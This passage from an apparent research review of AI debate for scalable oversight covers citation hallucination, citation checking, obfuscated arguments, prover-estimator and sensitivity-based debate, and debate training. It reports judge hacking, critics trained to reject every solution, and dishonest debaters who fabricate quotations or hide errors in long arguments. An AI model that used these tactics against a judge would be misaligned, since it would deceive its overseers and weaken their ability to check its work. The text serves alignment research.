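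Models that search the web invent fewer references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten such systems. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not work. The researchers looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate invented addresses from pages that had since disappeared. Between 3% and 13% of all the addresses had no record there and probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete.

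Most of this is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests addresses in the same way and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses the program classed as dead fell below 1% for all three, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

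A citation's link can work even if the page doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the sentence that cited it. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but only 47.7% of its claims had support. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, with 76.8% of its claims supported.

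Models cited sources less accurately when they did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained as good as before. The researchers think models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A language model did the checking, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgments to calibrate it. When uncertain, it counted the claim as unsupported. If several sentences had one citation at the end, it tested all of them against that source, including any the source wasn't meant to support. An unsupported claim may also be true, and newer models may do better. Even so, the gap between working links and supported claims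 is so large that checking only that a source exists would miss most of the problem.

None of these models was trying to win an argument, so their errors were presumably honest ones. This matters for debate because the debater defending the right answer will make such errors too. Suppose the judge starts undecided and checks one citation from one debater. If citations fail at rate *h* for honest debaters and *d* for dishonest ones, a failure means that the probability that this debater is defending the wrong answer is:

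*d* ÷ (*d* + *h*)

If 60% of dishonest debaters' citations failed, and 23% of honest debaters' did, as for the best model above, this probability would be 72%. If honest debaters cited as badly as GPT-5.4, it would be 53%, and the judge would have learned almost nothing. The 60% is invented, but the judge clearly learns more from checks when honest debaters cite carefully.

### What checking adds to a debate

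Khan and colleagues expected useful forms of debate to rely on evidence that the judge can verify. Without it, they argued, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right, and a judge who had not read the original would have no way to tell.

The opponent can object that a quotation is false, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a genuine quotation, and the judge has only one debater's word against the other's. If both sides always accuse each other, the judge learns nothing from an accusation. An existence check shows whether the accusation is true. This matters because the central claim behind debate, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, depends on the judge being able to recognise a successful refutation.

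In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that certified quotations give the judge "some ground truth". Asked whether training models to win would also teach them to manipulate, he said we have to rely on the other debater to point out manipulation. He added that judges could choose to accept arguments only from debaters clearly acting in good faith, under rules the opponent helps enforce. Such rules need facts that neither debater controls, and certified quotations are among the few available.

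### What checking may spoil

One objection is that a checker gives the experiment a source of truth that real supervisors won't have, because they can't look up a discovery that no one has written down. Khan and colleagues expected other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics.

This objection is strong against checking whether the debaters' claims are true. If software did that for the judge, the experiment would no longer test whether debate can find the truth. The objection is much weaker against checking whether a study contains a sentence and what the sentence means in context, because a person can establish both even if nobody yet knows whether the study is right.

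But any rule that favours checkable evidence also favours answers that are easy to support with quotations. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates their human judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 14%, it required a large inference beyond the text. A judge who trusts only verified quotations may therefore side with whichever debater has more to quote. Judges may also read too much into the label "verified". In the weedkiller debate, it would appear beside a quotation that reverses the study's finding.

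Full access to the sources raises a different problem, since the judge may no longer need the debate. Elasky and colleagues noted that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can see the passage. This doesn't matter to a user who just wants the right answer, but it makes an experiment harder to interpret, because a high score could come from the judge's own reading.

Checking also takes time. If two debaters each make three speeches with two citations in each, the judge has 12 citations to check. At three minutes per citation, this would take 36 minutes, more than three times as long as an average session in the COVID-19 experiment. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research reports should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it, so that verification takes little enough effort to be done at large scale. A rule that only requires debaters to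 give sources would let them cite a 300-page document without a page number, which makes checking almost impossible.

### Who should check

Checking quotations with software takes the least effort, and a debater's eloquence can't change the result of a string search. But the search can only show whether the quoted words appear in the source, and only if the software can read that source.

A separate model could also check context. The checker that Onweller and colleagues used did roughly this by comparing each claim with the cited page. But such a model makes mistakes too, and it may share the debaters' blind spots if it comes from the same developer. If it has to be as capable as the debaters to understand the source, the judge has to take a third expert's word on trust. A weaker, thoroughly tested model suits this role, provided the tasks are no harder than comparing a sentence with a page.

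The opponent has the skill to find a bad citation and a strong reason to look for one. The opponent also knows which citations the case depends on, so the judge doesn't have to check all 12. But an opponent's report is only another claim until someone else confirms it, and an opponent could waste the judge's time by challenging every citation.

Judges who check sources themselves don't have to trust anyone else's report, but they are slow, and weak model judges may not make proper use of what they find. Some ignored the labels on quotations, just as GPT-5 nano ignored the warnings about dead addresses. Jiang and colleagues would limit the judge to verifying the point that decides the experts' disagreement, but a dishonest expert might steer the dispute towards a point where the evidence looks favourable.

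The most promising arrangement is probably for the opponent to name the citation to check, for software to find it and show the surrounding passage, and for the judge to read that passage. In the weedkiller debate, the judge would only have to read to the end of one sentence. A debater who makes many failed challenges could lose the right to make more. In theory, a judge may need to check only a few steps of a long argument this way.

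### A comparison that would separate the effects

To find out how much of debate's success depends on checking, an experimenter could vary what the judge can check and whether the judge reads the arguments. There would be four levels of checking:

- No check: the judge sees quotations and references as the debaters wrote them.
- Existence check: software labels each quotation as found or not found in the source.
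- Passage in context: the judge also sees the text around each quotation.
- Full access: the judge can read all the sources.

At each level, some judges would read the full debate, and others would see only its citations, without the arguments. The second group needs the citations because otherwise those judges would have nothing to check for existence, and the test would credit the debate with any benefit that came from the citations.

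Let *D* be the judge's accuracy with the debate and *C* the accuracy with the citations alone. The arguments are worth *D* − *C* at each level. To find out whether a check makes the arguments more useful, the experimenter compares its effect in the two groups:

(*D* with check − *D* without) − (*C* with check − *C* without)

The following figures are invented to show how the results might look.

| What the judge can check | Citations only | Debate | Value of the arguments |
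|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| Existence | 56% | 70% | 14 points |
| Passage in context | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Everything | 85% | 86% | 1 point |

Here the existence check raises accuracy by 14 points with debate and by 6 points with citations alone. The extra 8 points with debate come from making the arguments more useful, probably because the judge can tell a true accusation from a false one. With full access, debate adds almost nothing, because these judges could find the answer by reading. If accuracy with debate and no checking were instead 70% in the first row, the fear that fabrication ruins debates would be exaggerated.

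The debaters must be free to fabricate quotations, or the experiment can't test whether checks help when debaters lie. Models trained to be honest might not invent quotations even if the rules allow it, so the experimenter would have to instruct or train them to do so when it helps them win. Dishonest debaters should also be allowed to make false accusations. The debaters should know which check applies, because a debater who knows that software will expose an invented quotation may quote real text out of context instead. Checking only that quotations exist could then change the kind of dishonesty without reducing it. Counting both kinds of misleading citation at every level of checking would show whether this happens.

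Some of the sources should be unreliable, as in the COVID-19 experiment, because otherwise the judge never has to assess reliability. Debaters should work from the original pages, not a model's expansion of them, because an error in the expansion would look like a lie by the debater. The experimenter should also record how long judges take, and ideally give every group the same amount of time, since a judge who reads more may do better just by spending longer on the question.

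No published debate study appears to have run this comparison. Existing experiments cover parts of it, but with different questions, judges and debaters. Rahman and colleagues tested debates whose sources the judge could not check. Khan and colleagues tested debates with an existence check, and also gave a model judge verified quotations without arguments. Parrish and colleagues gave people a strict time limit to consult a story, with and without arguments. Nobody seems to have shown judges the passage surrounding each quotation, or compared debate judges with and without a search tool.

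Cost may be one reason. With the invented figures above, a study would need about 180 independent verdicts in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the 14-point rise from an existence check in debates. To have the same chance of detecting the 8-point difference between the two effects, it would need nearly 1,200 in each of four groups. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 per group from people. Model judges could supply the larger number cheaply, but they tend to accept unverified quotations, so they might be a poor guide to how people would use the same checks.

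## How much of a long argument must be checked

An opponent who names the weakest citation saves the judge from opening the other sources, and the same could be true of steps in an argument. If a safety case for a power station has thousands of steps and one is wrong, the opponent can point to it, and in theory the judge has to rule only on that step. This works only if the opponent can find the error, and researchers who ran debates between people discovered that a dishonest debater can make that very hard.

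### Ruling on the last disputed step

In the prime-counting game, the debaters kept halving the disputed range until the judge had a single number to test. Debaters can narrow a verbal argument in much the same way. Debater A supports a conclusion with a few claims, debater B disputes one of them or objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, and A supports the disputed claim with smaller ones. The judge settles the last step directly, and whoever wins that step wins the debate. With perfect players this favours the truth, because a false conclusion always rests on a false claim or a bad inference that B can pursue.

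### The human-judgment oracle

To prove theorems about such debates, theorists replace the judge's ruling with an oracle, a black box O that takes a question *u* and immediately returns O(*u*), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses the oracle to represent human judgment and any other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. The debaters can predict the oracle's answers but may lie about them, so the judge consults real people.

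The oracle's answers count as true by definition. Suppose a debate about a weedkiller depends on whether a certain study found that half the bee colonies died. The oracle gives the answer, and the theory doesn't cover how a person would get it. A real judge would need some way to check the source. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judges whose answers vary at random, but if people consistently believe a false premise, the theorems guarantee only that the debate's outcome will match their judgment.

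### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little a judge needs to read. They defined the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits (0s or 1s) the judge must read, from the debate transcript and the question's input, to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays perfectly.

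Their main example is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The debaters disagree about the circuit's final output. A writes down the output of every gate, and B names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(*s*) bits in a circuit of *s* gates, and then three more bits: the output A wrote for that gate and its two inputs. If A wrote 1 for an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, A loses. Therefore:

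debate query complexity ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3

For a million gates this is about 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and for a billion gates about 33. The method is close to the best possible for many questions, because the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input.

The 23-bit count leaves out most of the work. A still has to write a million values, somebody has to find the bad gate, and the judge has to know what that gate is supposed to do. In a debate in ordinary language, the last step might be a sentence that makes sense only to someone who has read several earlier rounds, so the count gives little idea of how long a person would need.

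The definition also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For a circuit of modest size this hardly matters, because B can recompute every gate and compare the results with A's. But an argument about physics or economics may have no such procedure, and finding its bad step can be harder than answering the original question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power, and whether judges of debates between real language models can read as little as the theory predicts.

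### The physics debates

In 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debates between people on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Only the debaters understood the physics. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a target of more than 90% correct verdicts, with judges taking at most ten minutes to read and decide. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from their weak points.

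The team then made the debaters break their arguments into short claims and dispute one at a time. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. In a puzzle about an iceberg containing air, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air, and a debater could switch between the two depending on which claim was attacked. To prevent this, the team let debaters question a copy of their opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about which claim is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning.

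The researchers had no such remedy for the next problem. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, one researcher played both sides. The honest side knew that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, or someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. The researcher was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. A judge might still have preferred the perpetual-motion argument. But the judge would then have been weighing one whole argument against another, which the step-by-step method was meant to avoid.

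### A thousand plausible steps

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update*. Both debaters know that the conclusion of a long argument is false, but only a few of its steps are wrong and neither debater knows which.

They also gave a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement S that both sides think is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

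- S is true.
- If S is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, and an opponent who doesn't know whether S is true can't tell which. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, still with only one false, and as far as either debater knows, it could equally well be any of them.

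A dishonest debater could use a thousand steps to argue that a machine puts out more energy than it takes in. Each step concerns one part of the machine and looks reasonable. The opponent knows from the conservation of energy that a step must be wrong but doesn't know which, so they dispute one at random. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the judge finds that step correct and the dishonest debater wins. A hundred such debates would have only about a 10% chance of exposing the error.

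The judge can't take an opponent's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent would say the same about a correct argument of equal length. The judge would find every step they checked right in the correct argument, and almost every step right in the obfuscated one. Honest arguments in the physics debates could also be long and fragile. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the final claim to favour the honest side.

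Barnes and Christiano found that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. But they gave no figures for how often judges were fooled and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so the claim that the flaws were untraceable rests mainly on the experience of the people involved. One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. However, an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that kind of intuition is hard to justify to a layperson.

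### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debater write down every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if a task takes *T* steps to solve, the honest debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T*, which is little more computation than solving the task alone. The number of human judgments stays constant however large *T* is, and the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

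One example is a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. The model writes the contract with a full justification, a second model reads everything and points to a faulty step, and a person reads only a few sentences.

This would also expose the error in the energy argument if a person could judge each of the thousand steps directly. The opponent would predict what a person would say about each step and name the bad one. But a layperson may need a long argument to judge a single step. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is twelve levels deep, there are a trillion claims at the bottom, and no debater can write them all out. The original form of debate was attractive because the debaters had to expand only the part in dispute.

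### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a paper first posted in 2025, went back to expanding only part of the argument but changed the opponent's job. The debaters are now a prover and an estimator:

1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument into a few claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true.
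3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that claim further, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new claims. If these are inconsistent with the earlier estimate in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them.
5. At the last level, a person judges the claim, and the prover's gain depends on how far the estimate was from the truth.

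The estimator now only has to express the right amount of uncertainty about where the error is, rather than find it. In the energy example, it can report that one of the thousand steps is wrong and give each step a 99.9% chance of being right. The prover can't locate the error either, and will probably pick a correct step. The estimate for that step is off by only 0.001, so the prover gains almost nothing.

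Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, averaged over many questions, an estimator can counter a dishonest prover with computation comparable to the prover's. However, the computation required includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the thousand steps would have to be divided into small groups over several rounds.

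Unfortunately, a dishonest estimator can treat a correct argument in the same way. It can say that one of a thousand true steps is false and give each a 99.9% chance of being right, and the honest prover can show only that some estimate is 0.001 too low. The guarantee for honest provers therefore needs an assumption called stability. Suppose that each claim separately has at most a probability ε of being changed from true to false or the reverse. The argument is ρ-stable if, however these changes are combined:

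probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A small ρ means that minor doubts about the claims cannot add up to a major doubt about the conclusion. For an argument with a thousand steps that must all be true, ρ is 1,000. The honest prover also has to know the right answer to every claim that comes up.

If the only arguments available are unstable, the prover loses even when the conclusion is true. The method can't distinguish an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, so it protects the judge by rejecting both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable where the steps depend on imprecise human judgments, since people should distrust a conclusion that one small error would overturn. They suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument, because proofs are fragile in this way. Stability was also hard to define correctly. The definition in an earlier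 version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which later co-authors found and fixed.

### An attempt to train the players

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and later runs used versions with three and eight billion. The two debated questions about the long stories in QuALITY. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human oracle. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates, based on how far its probabilities were from the oracle's answers. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

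Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. In one debate after training, the prover's claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level of that debate, even though it could read the story.

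Guan and Hou compared these results with the theory, which assumes an estimator with accurate probabilities, arguments that split sensibly, players that learn good responses to each other, and a reliable final judge. All four assumptions failed in their runs. They concluded that ordinary training may never lead models to play honestly, even in a game that rewards honesty in theory.

That is a serious possibility, but the experiment is weak evidence for Guan and Hou's further claim that the failure was structural rather than a matter of scale. The models were small, the debates were shallow and the training was short, at around 100 batches. They also did not measure obfuscation, and a prover that can't split a claim coherently can't hide an error in the split. They say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate. They found that training can fail well before obfuscated arguments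 become the problem.

### When checking at random is enough

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler rule. Debater A splits the conclusion into claims and says which are true. Debater B calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those claims. If the conclusion is more sensitive than the rules allow, A loses at once. Otherwise B picks a claim at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues on that claim until a person can judge it.

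The measure of sensitivity, which computer scientists call fractional block sensitivity, equals the ρ in the definition of stability. If A's conclusion is false, B's random choice is a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a debater who claims that most published papers support some assumption. The figures below come from applying their reasoning to 99 papers and to the thousand-step argument.

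| A's argument | False claims needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one random check finds a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps that must all be true | 1 | 1,000 | at least 0.1% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |

B needs to know how the conclusion depends on the papers, but not which papers are flawed. Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repeated debates would catch a false answer at least 99% of the time. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

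Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. It still covers only stable arguments. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if human judgment is a black box. Any reliable method then needs a number of checks that grows as ρ*ᵈ*, counting those the honest debater makes on the judge's behalf. In doubly-efficient debate, the debater does this work instead of the judge. Repeatedly halving the thousand-step argument doesn't help either, because each split has ρ = 2 and ten rounds give a total of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

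A real debater might still beat this limit. A physicist who understands why a machine can't create energy may have a good idea where the mistake is, and so doesn't have to treat people's judgments as a black box. Experiments are needed to find out how often such understanding leads a debater to the error.

### What a test has to include

Most debate experiments so far could not have revealed this problem. Their debates lasted only a few rounds, and a single quotation or a failing input to a program could often settle them. A test needs questions whose answers depend on long chains of reasoning. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions with one clearly right answer but no simple, decisive argument for it. They also wanted the debaters to rely on understanding, not just on having seen the result. An experimenter could use arguments of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps to find the length at which debate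 begins to fail, and compare fragile arguments with stable ones of the same length.

The dishonest arguments must also be hard to fault. A model told to defend a wrong answer may make a mistake that its opponent spots immediately. The experimenter could instead follow the method from the physics debates, or change one step in a correct argument, adjust everything that follows from it, and keep a private record of the change. Before any debate, experts who know the conclusion is false should search for the error. If they find it easily, the argument isn't obfuscated. Guan and Hou likewise recommend tests with deep arguments and hidden flaws, once training is stable enough to make them worthwhile.

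The test needs to pair each dishonest argument with an honest one of similar length and style, and a critic must insist that the honest one contains an error somewhere. Otherwise a judge who rejected every long argument would get a perfect score. The share of honest arguments that judges reject also shows how much useful work the method would throw away.

Finally, the experimenter should record whether the honest debater named the false step, separately from whether the judge reached the right verdict. If the debater named it and the judge accepted the argument anyway, the judge was at fault. If the debater never found it, a better judge might not have helped. A judge who rejected the argument although nobody had found the error may just distrust long arguments, and the judge's verdicts on the honest counterparts would show this. The debater's success rate should be compared with guessing.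 If one step in a thousand is false and the debater can name only one, guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time, so a debater who succeeded 30% of the time would clearly understand something about where the error lay.

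## Debaters trained to win

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told an ordinary chatbot to argue and did little else to make it persuasive. As Irving and Askell warned, the honest side may then win only because its opponent has never practised defending falsehoods.

### Why prompted debaters prove little

Models can be unconvincing when researchers just tell them to argue for a wrong answer. In their 2026 study of debate training at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Its conclusions didn't follow from its working, and its responses sometimes mentioned that it was supposed to get the answer wrong. A judge can spot such answers without an opponent's help. GPT-4 was similarly unconvincing when it defended wrong answers about stories hidden from the judge.

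But a debater may sincerely believe the wrong answer it defends, and may then argue for it as well as it would for a true one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore compared how well models argue for and against their own beliefs in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They used 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They counted a model as believing an answer if it kept giving that answer when they repeated and reworded the question. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then argued both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

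All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues took this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when they gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. They suggest that lying may produce more elaborate arguments because it takes more effort.

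The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation. On a typical question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, debaters who argued for those beliefs would win more often without arguing any better. The experiment therefore does not show whether models argue worse for claims they disbelieve.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that models are less persuasive when they defend a false answer. People answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with a model for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. The model defended whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Defending the true answer made it more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answer. The study didn't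 test debate, because the model had no opponent, but it suggests that experimenters can't count on models to lie either badly or well. It is safer to make both debaters as persuasive as possible and test whether judges still choose the true answer.

### Self-play on hidden stories

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Their debater, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, first learned to imitate earlier debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a copy of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had retrained on human verdicts. At each turn the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the debate from each. Training made the debater more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident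 in its side.

The model's win rate against debaters from other stages of training rose from 31% before self-play to 67% afterwards. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers. When the researchers trained a consultant to convince the same judge, the consultant became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The researchers also tested both on GPT-4o, which neither had trained against. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that the consultant had learned what worked on one judge, while the debater had learned to be convincing more generally.

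These results are now mainly of historical interest. The debater mostly learned to quote more. The judge was also a more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was that they could read the story.

### Choosing the most persuasive of many arguments

Training runs are expensive and hard to control. In July 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many arguments and the researchers keep the ones the judge finds most convincing.

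For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every pair by estimating the probability that the solution was correct. Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* solutions at random from the pool of *N*, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If a solution's rank is *r*, where *N* is the best, the probability of selecting it is:

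(*r* ÷ *N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1) ÷ *N*)ⁿ

In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* is 1 and about an 18% chance when *n* is 10. Selection for the critic instead favours critiques that lower the judge's estimate. The experimenter can therefore vary how strongly each side is optimised to win without training either. However, the arguments for one question, including rebuttals, cost about $500, and the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

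On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection raised the judge's estimates but lowered the share of correct solutions, because more of the selected solutions only looked right to the judge. When the judge also read a critique, stronger selection improved the solutions. A critic also reduced this overfitting to the judge on proofs in the programming language Lean. On ARC puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

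The researchers also gave the proposer extra thinking time in place of the later speeches. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer improved accuracy on the first two tasks and reduced it on the proofs.

Selecting the critiques that most affected the judge made no measurable difference to the share of correct solutions, compared with using ordinary critiques. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's estimates over extra critiques did help, but choosing the most damaging critique added little. The benefit seems to have come from a less noisy score, which isn't what the theory of debate predicts.

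One of their examples shows how a critique can lead a judge to the right verdict for the wrong reason. A program for a problem about a random walk on a tree used an incorrect formula for the average number of steps needed to visit every point. For a walk starting at a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and missed the error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave the right number as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right number is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other. The stronger critique had identified an input on which the program fails, but the judge evidently hadn't checked the arithmetic.

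Arcadia Alignment did not rule out a benefit from training the critic. Their estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, so they could have missed a small benefit. A trained critic may also matter only once the proposer has learned to get past an untrained one. Finally, selection can only pick arguments that the model already sometimes writes, and it treats each question separately, whereas training can discover a trick that works on every question and then use it everywhere.

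### Better answers from a misled judge

Actual training did produce such tricks. Kenton and colleagues compare their work with runs by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which a proposer solved competition mathematics problems and a critic attacked the solutions. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B trained by reinforcement learning, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer gave more correct answers as training went on. By the end, it gave more than a proposer trained with the same judge and no critic, but fewer than one trained on the correct answers.

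Meanwhile the judge got worse. The critic earned its reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, right or wrong, so it learned to condemn every solution in strong language. When the critic had two speeches, it learned to save its attack for the second, which the proposer could not answer. In these longer debates, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected correct solutions.

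It may seem odd that a misled judge could still improve the proposer. The reason is that this kind of training compares several answers to the same question, so it needs only a judge that tends to score correct answers higher. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are correct, and that the critic has made the judge so harsh that it accepts only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right just 35% of the time:

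0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.35

A correct answer is still four times as likely to earn the reward as an incorrect one, so training favours correct answers. But a user who relied on the verdicts directly would do better to ignore them.

The evidence for the improvement is weak. The main comparison used a single random seed, and the team had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, training with a critic had no clear advantage over training without one. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of its reasoning.

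### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far. They used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept frozen, so it could not learn from its mistakes. Each round of the game worked as follows:

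1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution and a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

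One model played both roles and learned from both. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one run that rewarded correct answers directly, as an upper bound for comparison. The accuracy figures below are for problems the model had not seen in training.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
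| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept climbing. This is judge hacking. The proposer learned to write things that made the judge accept its solutions rather than to solve more problems, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same.

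Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak, and they are probably right. The baseline achieves 72.6% only if its developer stops training at the best moment, and on a task without known answers the developer can't identify that moment. A developer who stopped later would get a worse model from the baseline but much the same one from debate.

The higher peak closes 45% of the gap to the ceiling, but this figure is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the bottom of that run's confidence interval, the same two-point gain would close about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

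In the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value, and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. Slower learning might delay hacking by itself, so a baseline trained at the lower rate would make a cleaner comparison. But slower learning probably doesn't fully explain the lack of hacking. When the researchers played proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other, both sides seemed to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through, and the hacking seen in the baseline still hadn't appeared by the end.

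Two other ways of helping the judge without a critic did worse than the baseline. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the proposer learned to hack the judge even faster. When the proposer had to set out its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### A judge that could solve two problems in three

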